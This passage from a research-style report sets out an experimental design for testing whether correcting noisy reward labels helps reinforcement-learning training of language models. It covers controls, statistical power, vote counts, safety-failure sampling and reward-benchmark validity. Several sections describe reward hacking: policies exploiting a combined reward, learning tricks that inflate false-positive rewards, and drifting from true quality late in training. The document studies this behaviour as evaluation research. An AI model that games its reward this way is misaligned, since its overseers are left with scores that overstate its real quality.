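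right answers and as many wrong ones. For AceMath-7B-RM, whose $J$ is 0.59, an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes about 2,500 of each. This bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 290 of each. But a run with ten kinds of reward needs ten such samples, or 5,800 checked answers even on the smaller figure, and has to repeat them as the policy changes.

Zhu and Kang's database experiment came closest to this design. It had an uncorrected, a corrected and a fully checked version, but lacked the other two and covered only one kind of task.

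Two controls would show whether the test works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method with a null test on two samples of the same model, positive controls with a known effect, and equivalence bounds fixed in advance. Here the null test would compare two uncorrected runs that differ only in random seed. The positive control would be a run with enough injected errors to do obvious harm. If the test can't detect that harm, its failure to detect a benefit from correction is little evidence that there is none.

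A third control, for methods that estimate a separate error rate for each domain, is to run the correction with the rates assigned to the wrong domains. If the correction works just as well, the separate estimates don't explain the improvement.

### Which errors, domains and model sizes

The test needs natural errors, because a correction is only worth using if it works on them. It also needs injected errors, because only these let researchers know exactly which labels are wrong and measure how many a method catches, which Yeh and Li couldn't do. The injected errors should include random flips, wrong answer keys that recur on every pass, and errors triggered by a particular phrase, because these had very different effects in earlier experiments.

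Training several domains together can expose reward hacking that separate tests would miss. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking of a combined reward as a case where the policy that maximizes the combination is worse, by the true criterion, than some other policy. This can happen even when every individual reward is accurate, so auditing each one separately would not detect it. Suppose an answer is only as good as the lower of its correctness and safety scores, but training uses their average. An answer with scores of 1.0 and 0.3 averages 0.65 and beats one with scores of 0.6 and 0.6, although the second is twice as good.

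A test needs at least three model sizes to show a trend, because any two points lie on a line. The sizes should be far apart, for instance 4, 30 and 200 billion parameters. If a correction gains 4 points on the smallest model, 2 on the middle one and 1 on the largest, the small-model result is true but a poor guide to production. A trend is harder to establish than a single gain, because if each gain has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between the gains at two sizes has a standard error of 1.4.

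### How many problems, runs and votes

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. By the usual formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends applying to every reported score, a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1319}} = 0.0126,$$

or 1.26 points. The difference between two independently scored models has a standard error of 1.78 points, so the models must differ by about 3.5 points before a 95% interval excludes zero. Even a true difference of 3.5 points would clear that bar only half the time. For an 80% chance, the true difference has to be 5 points.

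Paired scoring narrows this considerably. Both models answer the same problems and tend to fail on the same hard ones, and a problem that both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the difference between them. Miller's paired formula is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A SE_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across problems. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.26 points and the threshold to 2.5.

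Sampling several answers per problem also helps. In Miller's example, where problem difficulty is evenly spread, averaging four answers instead of one halves the variance. Those answers must count as one observation because they share a problem. Related questions are not independent either. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

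None of this covers variation between training runs, which more test problems can't reduce. If runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power takes about ten runs per version, and detecting a 3-point gain takes about six. Most of the experiments with noise-corrected GRPO used one run per version. Giving matching runs in each version the same prompts in the same order may somewhat reduce the number of runs needed.

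Human preference needs far more data. This is how many independent votes it takes to distinguish a better model from an equal one with 80% power:

| True win rate | Votes |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues collected 12,190 votes over six days on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models. Each pair of models received about 190 votes, enough to detect a 60% win rate but not a 55% one. Fitting one ranking to all the votes makes the comparisons somewhat more precise.

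A test would also have to account for the number of comparisons it makes. Comparing four versions with the uncorrected one, at three sizes and on five outcomes, gives 60 results, of which about three would look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this across every comparison, not only the ones someone chose to report. Naming one main comparison before training starts is simpler still, and the obvious choice is the corrected version against the retuned one.

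### What to measure

Accuracy on verified answers is the easiest outcome to measure, provided someone has verified the test as well as the training data. Zhu and Kang scored their database models on a version of the BIRD test in which other researchers had corrected 161 of 498 questions. A production-scale test should also include subjects outside the training mix, where noisy rewards have sometimes done the most damage.

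Blind votes from people are the best available measure for open-ended requests. They can't be the only measure, since users may vote for flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed. Any automatic judge should have had no part in cleaning the data or supplying the reward, unlike GPT-4o in Yeh and Li's benchmark.

Measuring rare safety failures takes large samples. Zhu and Kang found no errors in 100 checks of their data and concluded, correctly, only that the error rate was probably below 3%. In general, zero failures in $n$ independent tests means the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so showing that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 responses takes 30,000 tests without one. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 responses from each model. If 0.1% of responses are failures, an automatic judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses would produce five false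 alarms for every real failure, so people would have to review whatever it flags.

An average can hide harm to people with minority preferences. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the corrected model's answers 55% of the time, and the other 20% prefer them only 40% of the time. The overall win rate is 52%, which looks like a small success. About 190 votes from the minority would be enough to detect the problem, or about 970 from the whole population, but only if the records show who voted. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) offers a cheaper first check, though it doesn't replace asking the people concerned. It tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. Its scores correlated with the quality of the resulting responses better than other benchmarks' scores did, both when the reward model was used to pick the best of several responses and when it was used to train a policy with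 PPO.

The last outcome is the gap between the reward and true quality as training proceeds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines it as

$$g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi),$$

where $\hat J$ is the policy's average reward and $J$ its true performance on the same scale. Subtracting the gap at the start of training separates an initial bias from one that training has made worse. The paper advises reporting both curves as well as the gap. If the reward rises by 15 points and true performance by 5, the gap has grown by 10 even though the policy has improved.

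The gap between the corrected reward and audited accuracy also directly tests the noise correction's assumptions. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, a policy that is right 60% of the time receives an average recorded reward of 0.52, which the correction raises to 0.60. If the policy learns a trick that raises the false positive rate to 0.3 without becoming more accurate, the recorded average rises to 0.60 and the corrected average to 0.71. A growing gap is therefore a sign that the error rates are out of date.

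A test can compare the reward with true correctness when the questions have answer keys. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged the true correctness of all 25,600 responses in each run, and its reward underestimated true accuracy by 0.04 to 0.06 at all 100 steps. In 57% of groups, all eight responses were right or all eight were wrong, which left almost no usable signal however good the reward was. Any test of a correction should report that share, because it limits how much a better reward can achieve.

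A test would have to show the whole training curve because results can reverse late in training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its best independent score, 31.2%, at around step 240. By step 600, the training judge's score had risen to 72%, the independent score had fallen, and the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 points. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained with two judges that reason before answering, one specially trained for judging and one off the shelf. The policy trained with the specialized judge had the higher peak, at 803 rating points, but by step 460 it had dropped to 501, below the other policy's 542. The winner depends on whether the policies are compared at their peaks or at step 460, so researchers have to fix the stopping rule before the run.

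### How well reward-model benchmarks predict the policy

Checking whether a correction raises a reward model's benchmark score would take much less compute than training policies. According to the evidence, this check works for catching bad reward models but works poorly for ranking good ones.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested their benchmark in two ways. They first had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses. The models' benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the responses they chose at 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

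| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the policy, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Related to the policy, poor scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Unrelated to the policy, or unfamiliar prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

The three poor reward models, which include some trained deliberately on flipped labels, gave clearly worse policies. Among the nine good ones, a 19-point range in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the policies. The correlation between benchmark score and policy score, computed from the published results, is about -0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero for nine models. One reward model built from a different line of models beat one of the nine on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, but its policy scored 54.5, compared with 60.7 for the other model's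 policy.

If this holds generally, cleaning that raises a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 from 50 to 68 might not change the policy at all. But it may not hold generally, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each policy's training, which could hide late declines like those in *Rubric Dropout*, and their nine tasks are a poor measure of what people prefer.

Frick and colleagues used human votes instead. They used nine reward models to label training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a policy on each set with DPO, and ranked the nine policies on Chatbot Arena. Scores on their benchmark, PPE, correlated at 0.77 with those rankings, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team chose the best of many metrics. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly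 below the original Llama model, though within the margin of error. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, possibly because a policy can exploit any weak spot. This is another reason to test domains together.

Other results mostly agree that general benchmarks are weak guides:

- Across 31 reward models, *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that raising RewardBench scores from about 80 to above 90 brought no consistent gains on newer benchmarks.
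- *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench 2 accuracy and policy improvement. Accuracy on prompts like those used in training was a better predictor.
- *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of a judge's verdicts barely predicted policy quality. A score that also took the judge's stated reasons into account had a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark.
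- *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models better at preferring substance over style went with policies less biased toward style, which is a narrower claim than better policies overall.

A benchmark score can therefore rule out a correction that ruins a reward model, but showing that a correction helps requires training the policy. Any preliminary benchmark should use that policy's responses to the prompts it will train on.

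### Affordable stages

The full design is too expensive to start with, but each stage can show whether the next is worth paying for.

The first stage is an audit in which reviewers check a random sample of existing labels in each domain without seeing the recorded answer, then sort the errors into slips, wrong keys, recurring patterns and differences in taste. With 400 labels per domain, an estimated error rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Ten domains would take 4,000 judgments, or up to two weeks at the pace of the Skywork annotators. If slips are a small share of the errors, a flip-rate correction would fix little and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

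The next step is a replay, which involves no training. Developers take saved responses from an earlier run, compute the advantages with and without the correction, and compare both with audited answers. If the correction changes neither the signs nor the relative sizes of the advantages, it amounts to retuning, and there is no point in testing it further as a noise correction. If it changes signs, the audit shows how often those changes were right.

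The next step is small training runs of all five versions, with several domains at once. Each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. At that rate, ten runs of each version would take 38,400 GPU-hours, about half a percent of what Reflection AI used on reinforcement learning for Beam. Agent tasks would take more compute. If the small runs left the question open, the test could then repeat only the corrected, retuned and better-labels versions on larger models.

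The final stage is a branch of a real production run. Developers save the model partway through and continue training three or four copies from that point, using the same prompts in the same order. One copy is corrected, one is retuned, and one or two are unchanged. Two unchanged copies give at least a rough idea of how much identical runs differ. A branch 2% as long as Beam's reinforcement learning would take about 140,000 GPU-hours per copy.

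Branching from a saved model has two limitations. The saved model has already learned from uncorrected rewards, so the branch can't show the effect of correcting rewards from the start. A short branch can also end before the policy learns to exploit the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, a branch covering only the first 240 steps would have shown steady improvement.

### Results that would count against correction

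Developers should write these down before the first run, with the size of difference they would treat as negligible.

- The corrected version does no better than the retuned one. The gain then came from the training settings, and nobody needs to estimate error rates.
- Better labels win at equal cost. The correction may work, but it is a poor use of the budget.
- The correction helps with injected flips and not with natural errors. Forward correction has already failed on natural errors, in Zhu and Kang's database experiment.
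- The gain shrinks toward zero as models grow, or disappears when domains train together.
- Accuracy rises while safety failures increase, minority groups like the answers less, or the reward pulls further away from true quality.

Establishing the first result requires showing that any difference is negligible, not just failing to find one. If developers regard anything under 1 point as negligible, the whole confidence interval has to fit within 1 point of zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, that takes at least 18 runs per version, and more if the measured difference isn't exactly zero. Detecting a 2-point gain takes fewer runs, so a study large enough to do that could still be too small to rule out a useful effect.
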